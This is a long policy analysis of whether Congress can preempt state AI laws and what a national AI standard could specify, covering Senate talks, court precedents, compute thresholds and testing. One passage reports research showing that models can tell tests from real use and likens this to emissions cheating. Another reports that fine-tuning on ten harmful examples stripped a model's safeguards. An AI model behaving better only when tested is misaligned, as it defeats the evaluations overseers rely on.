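In separate Senate talks, Majority Leader John Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were considering by mid-September a duty of care that would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that developers had taken reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The government could also block the release of some models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge those decisions in federal court.

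The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, but nobody published its text, so it is impossible to say which ones. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the main disagreement was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models.

On September 29, Cruz and Klobuchar said the committee would not act before the election. Cruz told Everett and Gold that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill" (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

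### After the November elections

Democrats won majorities in both chambers, and AI quickly became an issue in the contest to lead the Senate. In a letter published on November 19, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked the candidates, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, for a "day-one plan for responsible regulation" (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He wanted support for independent evaluation of models, clear rules to hold AI companies accountable and possibly a ban on AI systems that improve themselves. He also suggested a select committee on AI. He did not mention preemption, even though Colorado had just rewritten its AI law under pressure from a federal lawsuit.

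Van Hollen replied with a plan for mandatory independent evaluations, liability for developers and a bipartisan joint committee (Giella, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle*, 2026). Senate Democrats as a group were still debating how to set up guardrails quickly (Associated Press, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, 2026).

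The most important change for the states came in the House, where Trahan published a new outline of the FRONTIER Act on the same day as Hickenlooper's letter. The outline called for "floor preemption", which would let more protective state laws stand. Broadband Breakfast noted that Democrats will control the House when the debate resumes there in January.

A federal floor would largely remove the opponents' objection, but also much of the supporters' reason for wanting a federal law, because developers would still have to follow the strictest state's rules and any state could make its rules stricter. Someone would also have to decide which state rules are more protective than the federal ones. New York's shorter reporting deadline might easily qualify. Illinois's annual audit is harder to compare with the federal bill's continuous assessment, because a developer could argue that the federal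 rule already gives more protection.

A floor would also be difficult to enact. In his letter, Hickenlooper put the new Democratic majority at no more than 56 Senate seats, and most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. President Trump, whose framework asked for a minimally burdensome standard, could veto a floor. The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the midterms but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard.

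### The case for one national rule

Representative Obernolte argues that a clear federal framework would promote innovation, protect Americans and keep the country ahead in AI. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Obernolte's office, Scott Peters, a California Democrat who co-sponsored the act, praised it for setting uniform standards in place of fifty different state ones.

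This argument has some weight. A factory could build different mobile homes for Arizona and Florida, but training a frontier model costs so much that no developer will train a separate one for each state. A state that regulates training therefore in effect regulates it for the whole country. Voters in Ohio have no say over an audit that Illinois requires, but they will use the audited model and may pay part of the cost.

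The fear of outlier states comes from the same problem. In his December 2025 order, Trump singled out Colorado, arguing that its ban on "algorithmic discrimination" might force AI models to give false answers to avoid treating groups differently. Colorado's legislature has since replaced that law. Supporters of preemption can argue that companies should not have to spend two years preparing for a statute that never takes effect. In response, defenders of state regulation can point out that Colorado replaced a contested law in two years, while Congress took almost fifty-two to remove the permanent chassis requirement from the housing act.

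Few estimates exist of the cost of complying with these laws, and the likely costs vary widely. The frontier laws put their main burdens on companies with revenue above $500 million. For a developer spending billions on AI, writing a safety framework and filing incident reports in three states should be a minor expense, especially if each state accepts the same documents. Audits will cost more, and one that delays a release could be very expensive, but the FRONTIER Act would also require audits.

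Laws like Colorado's could be more expensive in total because they reach ordinary employers, lenders and landlords. A small firm operating in ten states might need a lawyer to find out what each one requires. A single national rule would probably save the most here, but the FRONTIER Act does not override these laws. The 2025 moratorium would have overridden them, but the Senate rejected it almost unanimously. Compliance costs are therefore an argument for a much broader law than Congress has seemed willing to consider. Prices under the HUD Code are also a reason for some caution about how large the savings would be.

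### The case for leaving states free to act

Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, called the preemption in the June draft a "generational mistake." He argued that it would make federal standards a maximum instead of a minimum and stop states from dealing with new harms while Congress stalls. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project made the same complaint and said the draft traded away child-safety, civil-rights and consumer laws "for nothing in return."

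Haworth's charge fits the 2025 moratorium better than the June draft, which offered federal safety rules and exempted state laws on the use of AI. But if a state required a developer to train its model differently to protect children, a company could argue that the law regulated development rather than use. The July bill resolved much of this problem by expressly protecting laws on minors and limiting preemption to catastrophic risk.

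Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, proposed a useful test: "A national AI standard should protect at least as much as it preempts". The moratorium failed this test completely. The FRONTIER Act does fairly well for the largest developers, since it adds continuous outside assessment and emergency orders to the kinds of duties states have imposed. It does worse for companies below its thresholds and for the months between enactment and the first federal deadlines.

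States have also been useful for trying out rules. The FRONTIER Act closely resembles SB 53. Both set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations, require published frameworks, and define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Illinois had passed its audit requirement before Obernolte and Trahan released their June draft. The mobile-home industry had borrowed from the states in much the same way for its voluntary standard. Under a permanent ceiling, states would no longer be a source of tested ideas on the three preempted subjects.

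Local conditions are a weaker argument for state rules on frontier models than they were for state rules on housing. Florida needed stronger roofs than Ohio because it has more hurricanes, but an AI-run cyberattack could hit either state. Local knowledge matters more for the uses of AI, which state officials hear about from tenants, job applicants and parents. Carson's point about delay still applies to frontier models. The federal reviews of new models that Trump ordered in June 2026 are voluntary, so the main binding safety rules for frontier developers still come from the states.

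## Can Washington override state AI laws without setting a standard of its own?

Congress can probably override state AI laws without setting a standard of its own, provided its law gives private companies a right to operate free of state rules. It has rarely done so, and only on narrow subjects such as airline fares. The president cannot override state law by order, and by December 2026 the administration's attempts to override state AI laws through lawsuits and agencies had produced few results. The 1974 housing act avoided the problem because it overrode state rules only where HUD had a standard in effect.

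### Orders to states and rights for companies

The main constitutional obstacle is the anti-commandeering rule. Earlier cases had established that Congress may not order a state to pass a law. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Congress also may not order a state not to pass one, since either way it would be instructing a legislature that answers to its own voters. The case concerned a 1992 federal law that barred most states from authorizing sports betting. New Jersey repealed some of its own prohibitions so that casinos and racetracks could take bets, the sports leagues sued, and the Court struck down the federal law.

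The Court rejected the defenders' argument that the betting law was ordinary preemption. It said valid preemption requires that Congress use a power the Constitution gives it, such as regulating interstate commerce, and that the provision be best read as regulating private actors, not states. The betting provision failed the second condition because it neither gave casinos a right to take bets nor restricted those that did.

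A provision can meet the second condition even if it is worded as a command to states. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 forbids states from enforcing laws on airlines' "rates, routes, or services", and the Court cited it in *Murphy* as an example of valid preemption. The justices reasoned that the clause in substance gives airlines a federal right to run that part of their business subject only to federal constraints. The housing act meets the condition more easily because HUD's standards directly bind manufacturers.

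### Would the moratorium have survived?

The ten-year moratorium that the House passed in 2025 came with no federal rules for AI companies. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, called it almost certainly unlawful. In *House Moratorium on State AI Laws is Over-Broad, Unproductive, and Likely Unconstitutional*, Goodman (2025) argued that it was not preemption, because Congress had never substantively regulated AI. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) likewise read *Murphy* to mean that Congress cannot bar states from a field unless it also creates a federal scheme that regulates private conduct there. The moratorium also did not depend on any conflict with federal law. As Hung (2026) points out in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, it would have blocked state laws regardless of their aim, whereas the 1974 act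 lets a state keep a rule identical to HUD's.

The best answer to these critics is that the Court in *Murphy* approved of a law that freed airlines from state control of fares while Congress cut back its own control. A detailed federal scheme therefore cannot be essential, and Fu and Phillips-Robins probably ask for more than the Court did. The moratorium's wording resembled the airline clause, and a court could read it as giving developers and deployers a right to build and use AI free of state restrictions. The betting law gave businesses no such freedom, because it stopped states from lifting restrictions on them.

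The airline comparison fits only part of the moratorium, which also covered rules a state makes for its own government. Goodman's example was a Texas bill requiring state agencies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a report for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, gave the example of a legislature's rules on how state judges use AI to draft opinions. Such rules do not restrict private companies, so a federal ban on them looks much more like the order to New Jersey. A court might well have upheld the moratorium for private developers but refused to apply it to a state's own offices.

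Goodman also doubted that Congress had power over products such as an educational tool that a Tennessee company makes for Tennessee schools. This objection is weaker because the moratorium covered only systems "entered into interstate commerce", and the Supreme Court has long let Congress regulate local activity that, added together, affects a national market.

The Senate's rewrite largely avoided the *Murphy* problem by making the moratorium a condition of federal broadband money, which a state could in principle decline. Alvarez complained that one draft seemed to put the whole $42.5 billion program at risk, not just the $500 million the bill would have added. Few states could easily have turned down money on that scale.

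### Deregulation on narrow subjects

Supporters of a moratorium often cite the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which began as a three-year ban on certain state and local taxes on internet access and online sales. Congress did not replace those taxes with a federal one. Goodman and Alvarez both reply that taxes are a well-defined subject, and Goodman adds that three years is much shorter than ten. They are right that taxes are well defined, but Congress kept renewing the ban and made it permanent in 2016.

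The airline act is a closer match, because Congress reduced federal and state control of the same subject together. Congress had decided that competition would serve passengers better. But according to *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025), the act left most state aviation law alone. States could still decide who pays for damaged luggage, how to zone the land around an airport and whether a pilot may taxi down a public highway. An equivalent of the AI moratorium would have displaced every state law regulating airplanes, which Bullock thinks would have been out of the question in 1978.

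Bullock, who works at the research institute LawAI, accepts that Congress may sometimes sensibly decide that nobody should regulate a subject. Most supporters of the moratorium instead promised a federal framework for AI later. Bullock expects banning state laws first would make that framework less likely, because Congress would have given away what it could offer in exchange for votes.

The Supreme Court considered a similar difference in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002). Jeanne Sprietsma fell from a motorboat and died after its propeller struck her. Her husband sued the maker of the motor, arguing that the motor should have had a propeller guard. The federal boat-safety law bars state standards that are not identical to federal ones, much as the housing act does, and it has a savings clause for common-law liability. The Coast Guard, which writes the federal standards, had studied propeller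 guards and decided in 1990 not to require them. Mercury Marine argued that this decision ruled out the suit.

The Court unanimously disagreed. The Coast Guard had found too little evidence to justify a national requirement, but it had not adopted a policy against guards. The justices accepted that a federal decision to leave a subject unregulated can sometimes displace state law, but only if it carries an authoritative message to that effect. They thought the Coast Guard's choice was consistent with letting states keep their authority until it adopted a specific standard. The housing act goes further. It expressly preserves state authority wherever HUD has no standard, so HUD does not preempt state law when it decides not to regulate a risk, even after careful study.

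### What Congress did with earlier technologies

Fu and Phillips-Robins studied aviation, food labels, car emissions, genetically modified food, drugs and medical devices, and nuclear power. Bullock focused on airlines and electricity, and found the same pattern in railroads, nuclear power, telecommunications and the internet. Neither survey covers mobile homes, which the last row of the table adds.

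| Subject | What states lost | What replaced it | What states kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, 1935 | Control of interstate wholesale sales | A federal commission | Retail sales |
| Car emissions, 1967 | Their own emission limits | Federal limits | A waiver, for California only |
| Nuclear power | Radiation-safety rules for plants | Federal licenses and resident inspectors | Laws with other purposes |
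| Airlines, 1978 | Control of rates, routes and services | Competition | Most other aviation law |
| Nutrition labels, 1990 | Their own label rules | Strict federal rules | Power to enforce the federal rules |
| Genetically modified food, 2016 | Their own label rules | A much weaker federal rule | No separate labels |
| Mobile homes, 1974 | Construction and safety rules on subjects HUD covers | The HUD Code | Other subjects, foundations, lawsuits and most zoning |

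When Congress overrode state law, it usually put federal law in its place, and it rarely took over everything about a technology. Fu and Phillips-Robins found three main motives: to keep conflicting state laws from splitting a national industry, to stop one state from setting policy for the rest, and to use federal expertise. The first and third fit the housing act, because manufacturers sold mobile homes nationally under varying state codes, which some states lacked the resources to enforce well. The second does not, because no single state was setting policy for the others.

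The timing also fits. Fu and Phillips-Robins think preemption works best once state laws have begun to conflict but before they become entrenched. Carmakers, for instance, wanted national emission rules only after New York and Pennsylvania began to consider following California. Bullock adds that Congress has preempted state laws only after the federal government had decided how to regulate. Congress had not decided that in 1974, because HUD still had to write the code. But states lost authority over each issue only once HUD finished the standard for it, which served the same purpose.

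These cases do not prove that every preemption law needs a federal replacement. They cover a small number of selected technologies, and the Constitution does not require Congress to follow its past practice. Bullock also concedes that a polarized Congress may now find it hard to pass a series of narrow laws, and that early state rules can lock an industry into bad practices. Fu and Phillips-Robins warn supporters of preemption that a single federal regulator may turn out stricter than the states, since critics accuse both the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Food and Drug Administration of slowing innovation.

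The Carnegie study is now partly out of date. In September 2025, Fu and Phillips-Robins saw little immediate danger of conflicting state rules on AI development. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws on frontier AI, though these closely resemble each other. Fu and Phillips-Robins had already named transparency rules for developers as a good place for federal law, and perhaps preemption, to begin.

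### What the president can do alone

An executive order gives instructions to federal officials and does not itself displace state law, as Bullock explained in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (2025). President Trump's order of December 11, 2025, called for lawsuits against state AI laws and directed the Commerce Department to list "onerous" laws and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. Two independent commissions were to look in the statutes they already enforced for grounds to preempt state law. A leaked draft had criticized California's SB 53 by name, but the signed order did not mention that law.

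Attorney General Pam Bondi set up an AI Litigation Task Force on January 9, 2026, according to Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*. The Justice Department first went to court against a state AI law on April 24, when it moved to join xAI's suit against Colorado, as Axios reported in *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The order had suggested arguing that state laws burden interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt them. In Colorado the department instead invoked the Equal Protection Clause, objecting that the law made companies prevent unintended disparities between groups while permitting some discrimination meant to promote diversity.

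Colorado's attorney general soon joined xAI and the department in asking to suspend the case, because legislators might change the law. A magistrate judge agreed and shielded companies from penalties until two weeks after any ruling on an injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*. The legislature replaced the act before the court ruled on an injunction. The suit may have hastened the act's replacement, but Governor Polis had wanted changes since before the executive order, and the department did not get a precedent to use against other states.

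The department's other known intervention concerned a Minnesota law against software that makes fake nude images of real people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the law took effect, claiming it violated free speech, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a page that tracks the case. In August the department filed a statement supporting xAI and citing the executive order. As quoted in Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026), the department objected that the law, unlike federal law, would cover a generated image of "a shirtless man in a swimming pool".

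The trial judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited so long to sue. On October 2 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota, put the law on hold while the suit continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). This is the most significant court order so far against a state AI law that the administration has opposed, but it would be a poor basis for a national standard. The Constitution's guarantees of free speech and equal protection also bind the federal government, so if Minnesota's ban violates free speech, Congress could not pass the same ban.

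In November the Justice Department announced another task force, this one to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement against the misuse of AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

### Broadband money and the two commissions

Bullock thought the threat to funding was the part of the order most likely to influence states. States had hoped to spend more than $21 billion of the broadband program's funds on things other than building networks. Rural states with small budgets need the money more than California or New York do, so the threat is weakest against the states with the most important AI laws.

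The legal basis for the order's funding conditions is uncertain. The order relies on provisions about approving states' plans and uses of the money. According to Lawfare, its implied theory is that the government can consider state AI policy when judging the public interest. States could answer that Congress set a formula for dividing the money and never mentioned AI. In November 2025, a federal court in Rhode Island rejected similar conditions that tied transportation grants to immigration enforcement. But under the broadband statute, courts must leave funding decisions in place unless they involve corruption, fraud or misconduct, so states might find the broadband conditions harder to challenge.

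The conditions and the list of onerous laws were both due on March 11, 2026. Commerce had published neither by late April, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). *New BEAD*, a later post on the broadband consultant's blog POTs and PANs, reported that the agency running the program had released only a small part of the money, to be used for more construction, and had given no guidance on the rest.

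The delay also held up the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The order directed the agency to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws, but only after Commerce had identified those laws. FedScoop reported that the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, promised to open a proceeding and said "we're open-minded on where that goes".

The FCC had already asked about preempting state AI laws in September 2025. Twenty-three attorneys general replied that none of the laws at issue was "remotely related" to limiting telecommunications networks, according to Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down on AI Preemption*. Their objection is strong because the FCC's powers come from a communications statute and AI is not a telecommunications service. Even Lawrence Spiwak, who supports preemption, called the attempt "a Quixotic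 exercise in futility", Bullock noted.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", went further in 2026. It proposed a policy statement applying that ban to companies that secretly distort their models' answers, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026). The FTC argued that Colorado's law seems to force such distortions and is therefore "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal law. It accepted comments until July 31. The proposal also covers Colorado's replacement law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law*.

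The FTC policy statement is the administration's only attempt to find a federal standard that already applies to what AI models produce. But the standard it relies on, a ban on deception, contains no rule about discrimination. Bullock pointed out that Colorado's original act prohibited only unlawful discrimination and required no false answers. A company could also avoid deceiving customers by telling them how it had adjusted its model. A policy statement usually cannot preempt a state law by itself, so the FTC or a company would still have to persuade a court.

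### Do state AI laws burden interstate commerce?

Even where Congress has not acted, a company can argue that a state law burdens interstate trade too heavily, as mobile-home manufacturers did without success. The Supreme Court made that argument harder in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens. Almost all the pork sold there comes from other states, so most of the cost fell on out-of-state farmers. The Court upheld the dismissal of the producers' suit. The law treated California farmers and outsiders alike, and its effects on farms in other states did not by themselves make it invalid.

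That ruling weakens the legal objection that California or New York is regulating AI for the whole country. The objection may be fair as policy, but California's pork law also changed how farmers in Iowa raised pigs, and the Court let it stand.

Challengers can still use an older test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a state law is invalid if its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. In *Pike*, Arizona had required growers to pack their cantaloupes in the state, mainly to improve the reputation of Arizona fruit. The justices in the pork case disagreed about how much of this test remains, but six were willing to keep using it in some form. Five thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden, but the producers lost, partly because some justices did not think a court could weigh money against animal welfare. A company with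 good evidence of high costs therefore has some chance of winning, but a small one.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz tried to use the *Pike* test in September 2025, arguing that laws like New York's RAISE Act would probably not make people much safer. Bullock answered that judges are unlikely to overrule a legislature on safety benefits, especially since the Court in *Pike* distinguished Arizona's rule from safety laws. The costs also look modest in California, where SB 53 mostly requires safety documents like those frontier developers already publish. Illinois's annual audits are more expensive and would be easier to challenge. A state that exempted its own companies would be very vulnerable to a challenge, but the three frontier laws apply based on a developer's size and models, regardless of its home state.

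## What could a national AI standard specify, when an AI system has no fixed physical form?

A national AI standard could prescribe steps for developers and set a pass mark for systems with one well-defined job, such as reading medical scans. No test is yet reliable enough to support a single safety pass mark for a general-purpose model. HUD had an easier task because a manufactured home has dimensions that an inspector can measure, stays much as it left the factory and serves one purpose. An AI standard has to specify which systems it covers, how to measure their safety, what to do when a system changes and how to handle unlisted uses.

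### Which systems the standard covers

The 1974 act defines a manufactured home mostly by its size, and until July 2026 also by its permanent chassis. Under the definition HUD uses, the maker of a smaller structure may opt in by filing a certification and meeting the federal standards. An inspector can settle most cases by measuring the structure, and a home that qualifies this year will still qualify in ten years.

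AI laws instead set a threshold for the computation used to train a model, which is 10^26 arithmetic operations in both California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, used the same figure. California counts later training as well as the original run, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). That includes fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model with extra data, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers.

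Computation appeals to lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and because more of it has usually produced a more capable model. The second reason is getting weaker. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer stated in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train. Some of them had advanced the frontier, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also noted. According to the forum user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, who cites a clarification by Sam McCandlish of Anthropic, the figure already includes later training, so California's broader way of counting would not bring these models above 10^26.

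Kaplan's statement does not take Anthropic outside SB 53. A reply to backslashN's post points out that the company's largest models may well have used more than 10^26 operations, and one such model is enough to make it a frontier developer. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* quotes the law's definition of that term as anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". But the law requires safety reports only on models above the 10^26 threshold, so a company could release one of the best models in the world without having to report on it to California. The FRONTIER Act would have the same gap and would also stop other states from closing it.

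California's legislature expected its definitions to become outdated. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any updates by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, according to *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* in the state's schedule of agency reports. The FRONTIER Act's thresholds could only go up, which is the wrong direction if developers keep getting more capability from less computation.

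Lowering the threshold also has a drawback, because it brings more companies under the rules. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026 used the same number as the EU, and the investor David Sacks objected that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Despite the low threshold, Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

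Lawmakers could also use a company's spending to decide whether the standard applies. A Michigan bill sets two minimums, $100 million in total over the past year and $5 million on one model, according to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. Spending is easier to audit than computation, but the cost of training a given model also falls as methods improve.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that developers base shared limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan welcomed the idea but pointed out that this loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which comes later. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. Kaplan warned that limiting pretraining alone could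 encourage developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

Developers can outgrow or avoid any threshold based on what goes into a model. A manufacturer that builds housing outside the federal code still has to meet a state or local one, but a model just below a federal threshold might not be covered by any safety rules.

### What a pass mark would look like

A performance standard for an AI model would need a test, a way of scoring it and a pass mark. A regulator worried about cyberattacks could give the model 100 hacking problems and require extra safeguards if it solved more than, say, 20. Another standard could test the safeguards by giving skilled testers 40 hours to try to extract instructions for making a nerve agent. Like HUD's wind rule, both would specify a result and let the developer choose how to reach it.

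The wind rule works because a pound of pressure is the same in every laboratory, and engineers know what it does to a wall. AI tests rarely have either advantage. In *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 published tests of language models. Many of the tests lacked a clear definition of the ability they were meant to measure, and only 16 percent used statistical methods to compare models.

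A model's score also depends on how much work the tester lets it do. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the time a person would need for each of 289 software and hacking tasks with the fewest tokens any AI agent used to solve it. Tokens are the chunks of text a model reads and writes, and they roughly measure its effort. Longer tasks took more tokens, so a test with a fixed token budget cuts off the hardest tasks first and can make a model look less capable than it is. In a standard for dangerous abilities, that error lets unsafe models pass, and a developer that pays for its own testing saves money by setting a small budget.

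An AI benchmark written into a statute could also stop measuring anything useful within two years. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, built a widely cited benchmark that measures how long a task can be, in human working hours, before a model fails at it half the time. A forum post, *My picture of the present in AI*, describes it as mostly saturated, meaning that the best models now score too high for it to measure them properly. By contrast, the 1988 wind standard that HUD's data plate refers to is out of date but still measures wind.

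Some models can also detect when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 at telling them apart, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Regulators faced a similar problem when Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognize the official emissions test and run their full pollution controls only then. An AI model could learn to behave better during tests without anyone programming it to.

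A federal pass mark would also have to withstand legal challenges. In *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation* (1972), the Sixth Circuit sent back a car-safety standard because regulators had not specified the crash-test dummy precisely enough for an "objective" test, which the court said must give identical results under identical conditions. Language models often give different answers to the same question, and their test scores can change with the wording of the instructions or the tools the tester provides. If Congress copied the housing act's demand for "objectively stated" standards, a developer that failed a test would have a good argument against the standard.

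Testing is still useful. A model that solves a hard hacking problem has shown that it can, so a high score is good evidence of danger, even though a low score is weak evidence of safety. Regulators could use such a test to decide which models need closer examination. HUD's first code was rough too, and government engineers did much of their fire research after it took effect.

Pass marks are more practical for narrow systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has long tested face-recognition software on photographs its developers have not seen, counting how often it wrongly matches two people. A regulator could fairly easily set a legal limit on that error rate. But the FRONTIER Act leaves most narrow uses of AI to the states and applies its federal rules to frontier models, for which nobody has a comparable test.

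### Rules for how developers work

Existing AI laws and standards mostly regulate the developer's conduct rather than the AI system itself. HUD also regulates conduct, through each factory's quality assurance manual, but its inspectors check the homes against a detailed code as well. The three best-known process standards for AI have no equivalent of that code. They are the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish, a standard written by NIST, and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001.

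| Standard | What a company does | What this guarantees | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework under SB 53 | Publishes and follows its own plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks | The public can read the plan, and the state can penalize the company for breaking it | Whether the company's limits are strict enough |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | Voluntarily follows advice under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage | A common vocabulary and a list of matters to consider | Whether the company followed the advice, since NIST certifies nobody |
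| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Runs a management system with an AI policy, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and corrections | If the company is certified, an outside auditor has examined that system | Whether any particular model is safe |

According to the California Assembly's analysis, SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures", so a developer can obey the law by following its own lax framework. Publication still has some value because customers, journalists and rival companies can compare frameworks and ask why one is weaker than another.

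GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) makes the best case for starting this way. AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. Under California's SB 53, the companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose their evidence. Government bodies then check the companies' claims, and lawmakers learn what to require later. California may already be moving toward such requirements. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced "next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight" in November.

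Checking what companies say is difficult even with their cooperation. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had unusually good access to evidence about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. They were free to publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence could also be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. Kaplan's proposed limits on frontier AI rely partly on the same property, the role AI plays in developing new systems.

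Process standards already have some legal force in the states. Colorado's original AI act offered companies a partial defense if they followed NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001, and Texas gives some protection to companies that substantially follow NIST's guidance on generative AI. Lenhart (2025), in *Do We Need a ‘NIST for the States’?*, describes states increasingly referring to international standards too. A national law could use the same documents without causing companies much extra trouble. When a senator asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whether the industry needed NIST to set standards, he replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

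A process standard also stays useful longer than a required test score. A duty to assess the risk of cyberattacks before release still makes sense when last year's hacking test has become too easy. But a company can keep thorough documentation and still release a dangerous product. HUD's inspectors do not accept a home with bad wiring, even if the factory's paperwork is in order.

### When the system changes

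A HUD label certifies a home as it left the factory. The owner may later add a porch or replace the furnace, but the frame and most of the wiring stay as they were. A developer, however, can change the model behind an AI product overnight, and a deployer can then fine-tune it. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues removed many of the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than twenty cents. A test of the original model would have been poor evidence of the altered model's safety.

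Regulators cannot retest every small change, so a law has to say which changes matter. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes its legal provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. But computation is a poor guide to a change's effect on safety, and the fine-tuning by Qi and colleagues would have fallen far below that threshold.

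The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a more practical approach to AI in medical devices by approving some changes in advance. A manufacturer normally needs the agency's permission for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. That rule suits a pacemaker better than software that improves as it learns from new data. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device, so the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without a new application.

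The FDA finalized its guidance on these plans for AI software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and how it will collect data, retrain the software, test each new version and release it. It also assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together. A company whose software looks for tumors in chest scans could plan to retrain it on images from a new brand of scanner. The plan might require the new version to find at least 95 percent of the tumors in a set of scans not used in training. If the version failed, the company could not release it under the plan.

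Such a plan combines a process standard with a performance standard, and it depends on a fixed intended use. The software may change, but it must still be used to find tumors in chest scans. If the company also wanted it to recommend treatment, the company would need to submit a new application. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, but a deployer's product often does, so Congress could adapt the FDA's method for AI that screens tenants or ranks job applicants.

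Medical devices also show how preemption can depend on a fixed specification. Since 1976, federal law has barred states from setting device requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that this also barred a patient's lawsuit over a catheter that burst. The FDA had put the catheter through full premarket approval, and the Court noted that the manufacturer of such a device must follow its approved specifications almost exactly. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had allowed a suit over a pacemaker. The FDA had cleared that pacemaker by a quicker route, mainly because it resembled an older device.

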